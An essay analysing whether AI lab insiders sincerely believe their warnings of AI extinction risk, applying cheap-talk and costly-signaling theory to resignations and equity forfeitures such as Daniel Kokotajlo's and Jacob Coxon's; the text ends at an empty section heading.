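# Costly Personal Signals of Sincere AI Risk Belief Among Lab Insiders

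## What AI lab insiders claim and why their sincerity is doubted

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many insiders (current or former employees, executives and founders of these labs) say publicly that the technology they build might kill everyone. In May 2023 the heads of all three companies, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* reports that hundreds of other researchers and executives also signed. The following year more than a dozen current and former lab employees published an open letter that said losing control of autonomous AI systems could lead to extinction, according to Digital Trends' *AI researchers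 warn of ‘human extinction’ threat without further oversight*.

The warnings became more specific in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was no "marketing stunt". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two colleagues who had not resigned backed the claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more worried.

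These statements concern future systems, and Hubinger called the risk from current models low, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Hubinger's 10 percent estimate is also less unusual than it sounds. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Most of those researchers had no frontier model to sell. But the survey question set no deadline and Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, so the insider's claim is considerably stronger than the matching 10 percent suggests.

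### Why a company might want to sound dangerous

Some critics suspect that warnings about AI ending the world serve as advertising, since a system that might outwit its own engineers sounds capable of handling a customer's bookkeeping and therefore worth investing in. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, develops this suspicion at book length. It opens with a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone in the room for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI destroying humanity. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna hold that such numbers rest on fantasy rather than data, and call the language of p(doom) a "ruse". They argue that it makes the builders look powerful, "if not godlike", and draws attention away from people whom automated systems have already harmed. One of their examples is Robert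 Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020 because of a mistaken facial recognition match.

This argument works even if nobody is lying. Bender and Hanna accept that people who sell AI as humanlike sometimes "believe their own marketing", but respond that what matters is whether the claim sells. The same applies to claims of danger, since an engineer's sincere fear can help sell AI as effectively as a fear invented by a copywriter.

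The other suspicion is regulatory capture, in which companies turn the rules that should restrain them to their own advantage, usually by keeping competitors out. The economist Bruce Yandle long ago described a common way this happens. Baptists want to ban Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, bootleggers want the same ban because it removes their legal competition, and a law that both groups support tends to last. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applied the theory to Altman, who had asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license AI systems. Yandle wrote that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?", but that a sheltered market would also reward the company that got there first. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman had told lawmakers OpenAI did not want to slow down smaller startups.

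The investor Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs AI startups, had already made the best-known version of the argument. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) grants that the Baptists of AI risk are sincere: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". The bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a cartel of government-approved vendors. He argues that the bootleggers win and the Baptists give them cover, even when the Baptists are right about the danger. He then questions the Baptists too. He says some are paid to be alarmed, some belong to what he calls a cult, and some who build AI express guilt about their work as a way of boasting about its importance.

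In October 2025, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge when Amodei published a plan for federal legislation on November 30, 2026. The plan included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks's reason: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Fixed costs don't shrink with the size of the firm. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take a tenth of one percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, and all of it at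 a startup with $20 million.

Whether the charge applies depends on which companies a rule would burden. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei said Anthropic tries hard to write proposals that slow frontier companies down. If a rule applies only to frontier models, the startups that Sacks has in mind never pay the fixed cost. Such a rule could still favor one frontier company over another. The critic Dave Karpf makes this complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that Amodei would impose on the whole industry the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

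Sacks also proposed a test of good faith in September 2026, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and ask for nothing in return, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The labs' usual objection is that a company that stops alone gives the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks, which goes a small way towards meeting the demand.

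The two suspicions are less compatible than critics tend to assume. A lab that wanted only to impress customers would have little reason to ask Congress for a power to block its own training runs, as Amodei's plan does. If its only aim were to shut out competitors, it could cite cyberattacks or fraud without mentioning extinction. But different people in the same company may have different motives.

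### What the warnings cost the companies

If the insiders' warnings are marketing, they seem a strange way to win people over. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found lawmakers and White House advisers describing AI leaders as a political liability. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary". A recent poll showed that most Americans think AI is bad for society, and the Federal Trade Commission was developing an investigation of both Anthropic and OpenAI. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (AI beyond human ability), and remarked that the builders themselves admit the danger, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport responded to Hubinger's post with *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People.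 This Is Not Okay*, which treats the estimate as an outrage in itself.

Public warnings about AI also create legal risk. A company whose leaders have said for years that its product could cause mass death will struggle to persuade a judge that some lesser harm was unforeseeable. This risk matters even if Congress passes nothing, because Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than through a system of approvals.

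It is also easier to sell AI by saying that it will save the world, as Andreessen, who has money in the industry, tells readers.

The backlash is limited evidence that the warnings were more than marketing, because some of the hostility has other causes. Officials told Curi that they resented Anthropic for being slow to disclose safety incidents and for muddled lobbying, and Curi does not trace the trade commission's investigation to the warnings. The warnings did not drive investors away either. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing at a valuation that, Nolan reported, could approach $2 trillion. The warnings could also have been intended as marketing and backfired. It is more telling that they continued after the backlash was obvious. Five weeks after Curi's article, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on the same day. This is evidence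 against the idea that the warnings are simply advertising, but it is weaker evidence against the capture theory, since a company hoping to profit from regulation would also ask for limits.

Critics often compare AI labs with tobacco companies, but tobacco companies publicly denied that their products were harmful, while AI labs publicly warn that theirs could be. In December 1953, cigarette executives met in New York and decided to answer the evidence on smoking by calling for more research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that the committee they founded the next year was meant to sow doubt. As late as 1994, Philip Morris maintained that the addictiveness of a substance was largely a matter of opinion, as *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* recounts. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes how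 internal documents later revealed that the industry had known its products were carcinogenic and addictive. An AI lab that is lying about the danger, by contrast, must be exaggerating the harm its own product could do. Yet Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that executives soften their wording for the press and express fear in private, which would mean they understate their concern in public. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) sees the difference from tobacco as a change of tactics, with a flood of possible future risks replacing manufactured doubt. Historians could eventually check the tobacco companies' statements against their files, but outsiders judging the labs mostly have to rely on testimony like Coxon's and on what insiders do against their own interests.

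### Sincere, certain, right

Arguments about whether insiders "really believe it" usually conflate several questions. People are sincere about AI risk if they say what they believe, whether or not the belief is true. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent can both honestly say "AI could kill us all," though they might reasonably lead quite different lives. Coxon's "could" doesn't indicate how likely Coxon thinks that outcome is, whereas Hubinger gives an estimate of 10 percent.

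The accuracy of a warning is also separate from its sincerity. Andreessen is confident that the Baptists mean what they say and equally confident that they are wrong, calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". Conversely, a cynic who repeats a warning for profit may be repeating something true. Even a large personal sacrifice cannot show that a forecast about AI is correct, except to the extent that the forecaster knows something outsiders do not.

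A person's sincerity is a separate question from their company's. Karpf writes of Amodei, "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying", but argues in the same article that this concern takes a back seat to commercial ambition, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Both judgments can be correct. A company has no beliefs of its own, so calling it sincere can only mean that its stated policy predicts what it does when following that policy hurts the business. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would take over. The removal is evidence of how reliable the pledge was, but it is very little evidence of whether Hubinger or Marks is worried about AI risk. Likewise, a researcher's honesty does not show that their employer will keep its commitments.

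### Pay in equity, and four kinds of act

Andreessen advised people judging the builders to "watch their actions, not their words". How much money those actions cost the builders depends on how labs pay. Karpf mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level staff at around $400,000 a year, and pay packages of eight or nine figures for top engineers at its competitors. Much of the industry's wealth comes as equity, meaning shares or similar units whose value follows the company's.

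Employees earn their equity gradually through vesting, commonly over four years in technology companies. Many contracts add a vesting cliff, the minimum time an employee must stay before earning any equity. If a grant is worth $1.2 million over four years with a one-year cliff, someone who quits after eleven months gets none of it. At one year, $300,000 vests at once, and another $25,000 vests each month after that. Someone who quits after two years keeps $600,000 and loses the unvested $600,000.

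Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because they do not trade on an exchange. Staff usually have to wait for a tender offer, a sale arranged by the company in which investors buy employees' shares at a set price. A stock market listing, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, makes selling far easier, though employees must often wait some months first. The cost of resigning can therefore range from almost nothing to a fortune, depending on the date. Former employees who keep vested shares also still profit if the company does well, so they lose money if their warnings hurt it.

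Four kinds of act could be better evidence of sincerity than a public statement. Some insiders have given up equity, or put it at risk, to leave or speak freely. Some have resigned in protest, publicly giving an objection to their employer's conduct as the reason. Others have left to found a rival lab, promising to build the same technology more safely. The last kind is the private precaution, a step people take to protect themselves or their families against an event they fear, without meaning it for an audience.

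## How a personal cost can reveal a belief

An engineer who gives up shares to warn people about AI can be easier to believe than one who gives the same warning and keeps the shares. Since the 1970s, economists and biologists have been working out the conditions this depends on.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if listeners cannot verify it and the speaker can lie without any direct cost, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* defines it. Cheap talk can still be informative. A passenger who asks a friend for the right platform has good reason to believe the answer, because the friend gains nothing by lying. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* describe the two extremes. If speaker and listener want the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything and the listener can believe it. If their interests are directly opposed, the listener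 can do no better than to ignore the words, which game theorists call babbling.

Most real cases lie between those extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models them with a sender who knows more than the receiver. The sender makes a report, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more the receiver can learn.

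A simple version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an insider knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the public considers every value equally likely. The public wants regulation exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The insider wants it 0.1 stricter, perhaps because strict rules would hurt a competitor. If the public took exact reports at face value, an insider who knew the danger to be 0.5 would report 0.6. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the insider would add more to compensate, and exact reports would soon be useless.

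The insider can still communicate with two words, however, saying "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The public then sets regulation at the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. An insider who knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants regulation of 0.4, halfway between those two levels, and so gains nothing by moving the boundary. If the insider wanted regulation to be 0.25 stricter than the public did, even these two words would convey nothing about the danger.

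"AI could kill everyone" is a coarse report of this kind. An honest person who is unsure would also be vague, so the vagueness isn't evidence of bad faith. A more serious difficulty is that people listening to AI executives don't know which way the executives lean, whereas the public in the example knows the insider's leaning and can allow for it. Andreessen and Coxon, for instance, disagree about whether the executives overstate or understate the danger.

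### Spence's job market

Employers face a similar problem, since both good and bad applicants say they are good. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how employers can use applicants' choices to tell the good ones from the bad.

In Spence's main example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Either kind of worker can acquire education, which in this example does not improve their work. To acquire an amount y of education, a less productive worker must spend y in money, time and effort, while a more productive worker spends only half as much.

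Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Workers then do best by getting either exactly y* or no education. A less productive worker who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is greater than 1. A more productive worker who meets it ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is less than 2. So when y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers meet the requirement. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because different types of people choose differently and nobody has a reason to change.

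The sorting depends on the difference in cost. If education cost both kinds of worker the same, any requirement worth meeting for one would be worth meeting for the other. Spence also shows that every worker can get the education without the employer learning anything from it. Suppose half the workers are of each kind, and the employer pays 1.5, the average productivity, to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Even the less productive workers would then get the education, because they would have 1.1 left after its cost, instead of 1 without it.

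In Spence's account, workers need not think of themselves as signaling, so an AI engineer's quitting only to stop building something frightening can be as informative as quitting to make a point. Spence also counts any other return to education, such as status, as part of the reward, which matters for AI insiders too.

In Spence's model, employers eventually learn how productive each worker is and correct any mistaken beliefs about what education indicates. The public, however, seldom learns whether a departing researcher was really afraid, so little will correct people who start out too impressed by resignations or too cynical about them.

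### When only believers act

Spence's reasoning applies to lab insiders with small changes. Suppose a believer and a pretender both say that AI could kill everyone, but only the believer means it. Each can make the same sacrifice, such as leaving before some equity vests. The sacrifice has a cost, C, and brings a reward, R, to anyone who makes it, including money, job offers, attention and esteem. The believer also gains B, the value of warning people or of no longer contributing to something that might kill them.

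The pretender stays put if the reward is less than the cost, R < C. The believer acts if the reward and the additional benefit together at least cover the cost, C ≤ R + B. Only believers act when both conditions hold:

R < C ≤ R + B

Subtracting R from every part gives 0 < C − R ≤ B. The net cost, C − R, must be above zero to deter pretenders and at most B for believers to act.

The window's size is B, and its position depends on R. Suppose, using invented figures, that B is worth $500,000 to a believer and the sacrifice costs $900,000. The table shows how the meaning of the same sacrifice changes as the reward increases.

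| Reward (R) | Costs at which only believers act | Who would give up $900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | up to $500,000 | nobody |
| $500,000 | above $500,000 and up to $1 million | believers only |
| $1 million | above $1 million and up to $1.5 million | believers and pretenders |

The last two cases could produce the same headline about a $900,000 sacrifice, but observers would learn something about sincerity only from the one with a $500,000 reward. With a $2 million reward, a person could give up $1.9 million and still be $100,000 better off. Some reward is necessary here, though, because without one the sacrifice is too expensive even for believers. A moderate reward makes it affordable for them while still deterring pretenders.

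Whether a resignation counts as a sacrifice here depends on the rewards the person expected when deciding, rather than those they received. Someone who expected obscurity made a sacrifice even if they later became famous. What people received after resigning is only a rough guide to what they expected.

The same dollar loss is also a bigger sacrifice for some people than for others. Losing $1 million would take half the wealth of an employee who has $2 million, but only 2 percent of the wealth of one who has $50 million. A rich pretender might therefore willingly pay an amount that would deter a poorer one.

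A larger complication is that B need not come from fear of extinction. Someone who is exhausted, dislikes the chief executive, or objects to military contracts also gains by leaving. Their willingness to sacrifice something to leave shows that they valued leaving for more than the public reward, but not why. The explanation they give may narrow the possibilities, but it is another statement that they could make without sacrificing anything.

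Sincere people can also have a B of zero or less. An alignment researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone, and that their own work makes this less likely, would expect resigning to harm the world as well as cost them money. Hubinger warned of extinction but stayed at Anthropic. The inequality gives no reason to think that a sincere person in that position would have left.

Even when B is positive, the available sacrifices may all be too small or too large. In Spence's example, education comes only in amounts of one or three units. One unit is too little to distinguish the better workers, and three cost them more than they gain. Employees likewise cannot partly resign. Suppose an insider in the middle row of the table could leave today and lose $2 million, or wait for a vesting date and lose nothing. Neither cost falls within the window. Nobody would leave today, and both believers and pretenders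 would leave after the vesting date.

Finally, the reward depends partly on how observers interpret the act. If the public sees resigning as proof of courage, its admiration for people who resign raises R. Pretenders for whom resigning was not worth the loss may then find it worthwhile, so public trust in a sacrifice can reduce its value as evidence of belief.

### Costly signals can be dishonest

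People often shorten this reasoning to "costly signals are honest". That phrasing comes largely from biology, where the idea was influential for a long time before critics showed it was flawed.

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that peacocks grow tails that seem to make survival harder because the handicap tests their quality. A male who survives despite the tail must be of high quality, he reasoned, so females can rely on it as a signal. He later argued that signals must be costly to be reliable, and that the waste itself makes them reliable. Other biologists were skeptical. Richard Dawkins objected that the argument, taken to its conclusion, implies that males would evolve to have one leg and one eye.

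Most biologists came to accept Zahavi's major claims after Grafen presented a mathematical model in *Biological signals as handicaps* (1990) and concluded that it vindicated them. In the model, males choose how much to display, and a given level of display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Better males therefore display more, and females who judge males by their display judge correctly.

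Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model never supported Zahavi's principle. Signals in the model are honest because it assumes that each extra unit of display costs low-quality males more, much as education costs less productive workers more in Spence's model. The costs that honest males actually bear don't explain their honesty, and later models that Penn and Számadó review show that such costs are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A low-quality male stays honest because of the cost he would incur by cheating.

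A signal can be reliable even if honest senders sacrifice nothing to send it. Penn and Számadó describe a model by the biologist Magnus Enquist in which two animals compete for food and each can signal "strong" or "weak" without sacrificing anything. A weak animal that signals strength can scare off other weak animals, but it sometimes ends up fighting a strong one. If the expected damage from bluffing is greater than the expected gain, weak animals signal truthfully. Sworn testimony works similarly, because a liar risks prosecution while a truthful witness loses little by testifying. An insider who repeats a specific, checkable allegation under oath may therefore provide better evidence than one who gives up a fortune but says something vague.

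A signal can also be honest because senders differ in benefit rather than cost. In the last example, the believer and the pretender face the same C and receive the same R, but the believer also gains B from the act. Subtracting B from the believer's cost would turn the example back into Spence's, in which the sacrifice is greater for pretenders.

Biologists still argue about how much of the older theory to keep. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (2022) agrees with Penn and Számadó that some of Zahavi's ideas conflict with Darwinian logic, but presents the handicap hypothesis as a claim about costs that high-quality individuals can bear more easily. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) want to replace the terms "handicap" and "costly signaling" with "trade-offs", and complain that other researchers still use the old terms. But Grafen also required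 display to cost lower-quality males more, so neither side thinks a high cost alone makes a signal honest. So a $10 million sacrifice is weak evidence of sincerity if a pretender would have found it just as worthwhile.

Social disapproval can also make pretending riskier. *The function of hypocrisy norms* presents a model in which people condemn any mismatch between words and deeds, which helps to separate cooperative people from the rest. Where such a norm exists, an insider who warns of extinction and then pursues career advancement as usual invites ridicule. Living up to the warning is easier for someone who believes it, so even a statement that requires no sacrifice becomes a little riskier for a pretender.

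### Conviction, money and image

The inequality treats R as one sum that is the same for everyone. In reality people differ in how much they want money and how much they want admiration, and observers can't see either. In 2006 the economists Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, built a model of good deeds with a separate term for each motive. With slightly simplified symbols, a person chooses the size of the deed, a, to make this total as large as possible:

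v·a + m·y·a − C(a) + p·E(v | a, y) − g·E(m | a, y)

The term v·a is the intrinsic motive, where v is how much the person cares about the deed itself. The term m·y·a is the material reward, where y is the payment per unit and m is how much the person values money. C(a) is the cost of the deed. The last two terms are about reputation. E(v | a, y) is how much observers think the person cares, given the deed and the payment, and p is how much the person wants to seem caring. E(m | a, y) is how greedy observers think the person is, and g is how much the person wants to avoid seeming greedy.

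For an AI insider, v would include fear of the technology and a desire to do something about it. The v·a term corresponds to B in the earlier inequality, and the payment and reputation terms together make up R.

Observers see only the deed, which reflects the sum of all these motives. If there is no payment and everyone cares equally about reputation, observers can still work out v exactly, because they know how much of the deed is due to reputation and can subtract it.

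The difficulty begins when people differ in ways that observers can't see. With a payment on offer, a large deed could come from someone who cares a great deal or from someone who likes money. If v and m vary independently and everyone has the same concern for reputation, observers who update rationally give the deed a weight of

1 / (1 + y²·s²)

when they estimate v, where s is how widely people vary in love of money compared with how widely they vary in caring. If the two vary equally, s is 1. The weight is then 1 when there is no payment, one half when y is 1, and one fifth when y is 2.

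Differences in vanity have the same effect even when no money is involved. If differences in people's desire for admiration affect their behavior as much as differences in their convictions do, the weight again falls to one half. Publicity makes this worse, because a bigger audience gives vain people more reason to act. In one version of the model, once a deed is already highly visible, making it eight times as visible only doubles the reputational incentive to do it, since observers increasingly attribute good deeds to a wish to be seen.

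A blood donation experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson supports Bénabou and Tirole's model. Among its 238 subjects, 52 percent of women were willing to join a donor program without pay. That fell to 30 percent when the researchers offered about $7, and rose to 53 percent when subjects could give the money to charity. Men's willingness changed much less, from 28 percent without pay to 37 percent with pay and 33 percent with the charity option. The model fits these numbers if women care more than men about appearing compassionate, but the experiment did not measure that. There were also only about 40 people of each sex in each condition. The results therefore suggest, but do not establish, that a payment can spoil the image of a good deed and that giving the payment away can restore it.

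An AI lab insider who gives up equity and tells nobody provides the purest evidence of conviction, but nobody sees it. Announcing the sacrifice in an interview lets people see the evidence but gives them more reason to discount it. Bénabou and Tirole note the same tension in charity, where anonymous gifts usually make up less than 1 percent of donations, yet people admire them most. The best public evidence may therefore be a quiet sacrifice that somebody else uncovers.

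Even a sacrifice made in secret can be partly for show, because people also want to think well of themselves. The same equation describes someone who acts partly to be able to say later, "I am the kind of person who does this." That motive could lead a person to exaggerate their fear without meaning to deceive anyone.

People with something to hide may need esteem most. *A theory of hypocrisy* (Hallman and Spiro, 2023) describes conditions under which the people society most despises behave like those it most reveres, while everyone in between does not. An employee about to be blamed for a scandal might gain more from resigning on principle than a colleague with a clean record would.

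### From a sacrifice to a probability

Because people act from so many motives, no sacrifice perfectly separates believers from pretenders, but observers can still ask how much more often sincere people make it. The likelihood ratio is the proportion of sincere people who make the sacrifice divided by the proportion of insincere people who do. Multiplying the initial odds that a person is sincere by this ratio gives the odds after the person makes the sacrifice.

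In an example with invented numbers, 2,000 lab employees say that AI could kill everyone, and half of them mean it. If 4 percent of the sincere employees and 0.4 percent of the insincere ones give up a large sum to leave and speak, then 40 sincere people and 4 insincere ones make the sacrifice. The likelihood ratio is 10, and someone who makes the sacrifice has a 91 percent chance (40 in 44) of being sincere.

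The signal weakens if admirers offer status rewards, such as speaking invitations, jobs and grants, to people who leave. In this example, the rewards raise the departure rate among sincere employees to 5 percent, but they have a larger effect on insincere employees, whose rate rises to 1.6 percent. Those who leave now include 50 sincere people and 16 insincere ones. The ratio of sincere to insincere people has fallen to about 3.1, and the probability that someone who leaves is sincere has fallen to 76 percent, although each person gave up as much as before.

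| Invented case | Sincere who act | Insincere who act | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sincerity, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No status reward | 4% | 0.4% | 10 | 91% |
| Status reward | 5% | 1.6% | about 3.1 | 76% |

The starting odds also matter, so two reasonable people can agree about how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the person is sincere. A cynic who thinks only one in ten of these employees is sincere would move to 53 percent after seeing the sacrifice without status rewards, and to 26 percent after seeing it with them.

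Observers learn very little when an employee stays. Without status rewards, 96 percent of sincere employees and 99.6 percent of insincere ones make no sacrifice. The likelihood ratio is about 0.96, which lowers the probability of sincerity from 50 percent to 49 percent. "They would have quit if they believed it" is therefore a poor argument wherever few believers quit. Even if 30 percent of sincere employees made the sacrifice, staying would lower the probability only to 41 percent.

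Bénabou and Tirole find a similar asymmetry when some people have hidden reasons for not acting, which could include a mortgage or a visa tied to the job. These reasons reduce the shame of doing nothing but not the honor of acting. The reverse happens when circumstances force some people to act, because observers then give less credit to everyone who acts. If managers were about to dismiss an employee who resigned in protest, the employee gave up much less by resigning than it appeared.

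Estimating how many colleagues are sincere from the number who make a sacrifice also requires knowing how often sincere and insincere employees make it. Those rates depend on how well the outside world treats people who leave. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 employees who repeat the warning give up equity to leave. If 4 percent of sincere employees and 0.4 percent of insincere ones would do this, the 20 departures would suggest that about 44 percent of the 1,000 are sincere. With rates of 5 and 1.6 percent, they would suggest about 12 percent.

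The signaling models show how to set up these calculations but don't provide any of the rates. To estimate them, an investigator would have to find out, without relying on insiders' sacrifices, which of them believe their own warnings, and then count how many believers and nonbelievers gave something up. Company records could show how much equity people forfeited. An anonymous survey might give some idea of who believes what, since respondents would have no audience to impress. The rewards people expected when they decided would be harder to reconstruct, because those who left have reason to remember expecting little.

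The rate among insincere people is the hardest to measure and the most important. In the example without status rewards, it is based on 4 people in 1,000. If the true number were 8, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 5 and the probability of sincerity from 91 to 83 percent.

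## Giving up equity to leave or to speak

Journalists have described two former lab insiders as giving up equity because of AI risk. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement, although OpenAI's terms allowed it to cancel equity he had already earned. He risked most of what his family owned but probably lost none of it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He lost that equity, but reports of his resignation don't state its value.

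### Kokotajlo refuses to sign

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and the company asked him to forecast AI progress. In an earlier job he had predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program able to do anything a person can, might arrive in 2050. By 2024 he saw a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2027, and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He gave these figures to The New York Times, in a report that the NZ Herald reprinted, and said he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety". Altman claimed to agree, he said, but little changed. When he quit, he emailed his team that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

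Quitting alone did not endanger the equity Kokotajlo had earned. OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which they could sell only at tender offers the company hosted. On joining, employees signed a document that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or lose even their vested units. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue, but Kelsey Piper of Vox, who saw the one OpenAI gave to departing employees, wrote that it forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the passage. In two cases that Piper reviewed later, former employees had seven days to decide whether to sign, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

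Kokotajlo therefore made two decisions. He gave up his salary and unvested units by quitting, and would have lost them whether or not he signed. Refusing to sign also put his vested units at risk, and gained him only the freedom to criticize OpenAI, which was still limited by confidentiality obligations from when he joined.

Kokotajlo told the Times that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, while TIME put it at about $2 million. He had earlier written online that the units were hard to value but probably made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. When a reader asked whether the family had $100 or only $15 left for every $85 he gave up, he said $15. Having $100 left would have meant a loss of 46 percent of their wealth. If $1.7 million was exactly 85 percent, the family had $2 million in total and would have had $300,000 without the units.

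Kokotajlo explained that he wanted to keep the ability to criticize the company. He added that he wasn't sure yet what he wanted to say, was a bit scared of media attention, and didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He gave the 85 percent estimate only after someone suggested that donors compensate him, and he asked people not to worry about his family. If he had given up a fortune to become famous, he probably would have had something ready to say. His reluctance did not last long, and by June 2024 he was an organizer of the open letter from current and former lab employees and was criticizing OpenAI by name in the Times.

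### Whether he kept the equity

Vox revealed the exit terms in May 2024, and OpenAI backed down within days. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision for canceling equity but said he had not known about it. Gizmodo noted that he had reportedly signed some documents with such provisions, which makes his denial harder to accept.

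OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not canceled, and would not cancel, any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from it unless the company had also promised not to criticize them, Quartz reports.

Kokotajlo had left with vested units and without signing, so this promise covered him. He almost certainly kept the equity, unless OpenAI broke a written commitment that journalists were watching closely. This is an inference from the promise, but later press accounts are consistent with it. The Times wrote in June that he "was prepared to forfeit" the equity, not that he had forfeited it. Before the reversal, Kokotajlo and others wrote online about equity he "gave up", and people who repeat those accounts today overstate what he lost.

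The loss Kokotajlo expected, though, is better evidence of his sincerity than the loss he suffered. He decided in April, when the written terms gave him 60 days to sign or lose his units, and he later wrote as if the units were gone. OpenAI changed its policy afterwards, so the change cannot have influenced his decision. Once the company had promised not to cancel vested units, departing employees could refuse to sign without risking them, so refusing was no longer much evidence of sincerity.

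### Coxon leaves two months early

Coxon announced his resignation on the social network X on September 8, 2026. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune, and Forlini (2026) counted over 150 million views two days later.

Coxon discussed his equity the day after the announcement, in an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He said he had worked at Anthropic for four months, and that employees' stock vested only after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

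Unlike Kokotajlo, who had already earned the units he risked, Coxon lost equity he had never owned. The loss was still a real cost, because two more months of work would have secured part of that equity. If Anthropic's grants vest evenly over four years once an employee passes the cliff, as is common in the industry, an eighth of Coxon's grant would have vested in early November. Anthropic was already preparing for a stock market listing when he left, so he could expect the shares he gave up to become much easier to sell.

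The cost of leaving after four months also depends on the employer's rules. OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was abolishing the cliff, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI made a similar change in summer 2025. A new researcher who resigned from OpenAI after four months in September 2026 could have kept whatever equity had vested, so the same warning would have been less of a sacrifice.

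Coxon's reward is easier to see than his loss. His warning drew 150 million views, and Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance* lists a public conversation with him on November 9, about when his first Anthropic equity would have vested. He could hardly have expected that many views, but someone resigning from a famous company with a warning about human extinction could expect some attention.

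### How to price a forfeiture

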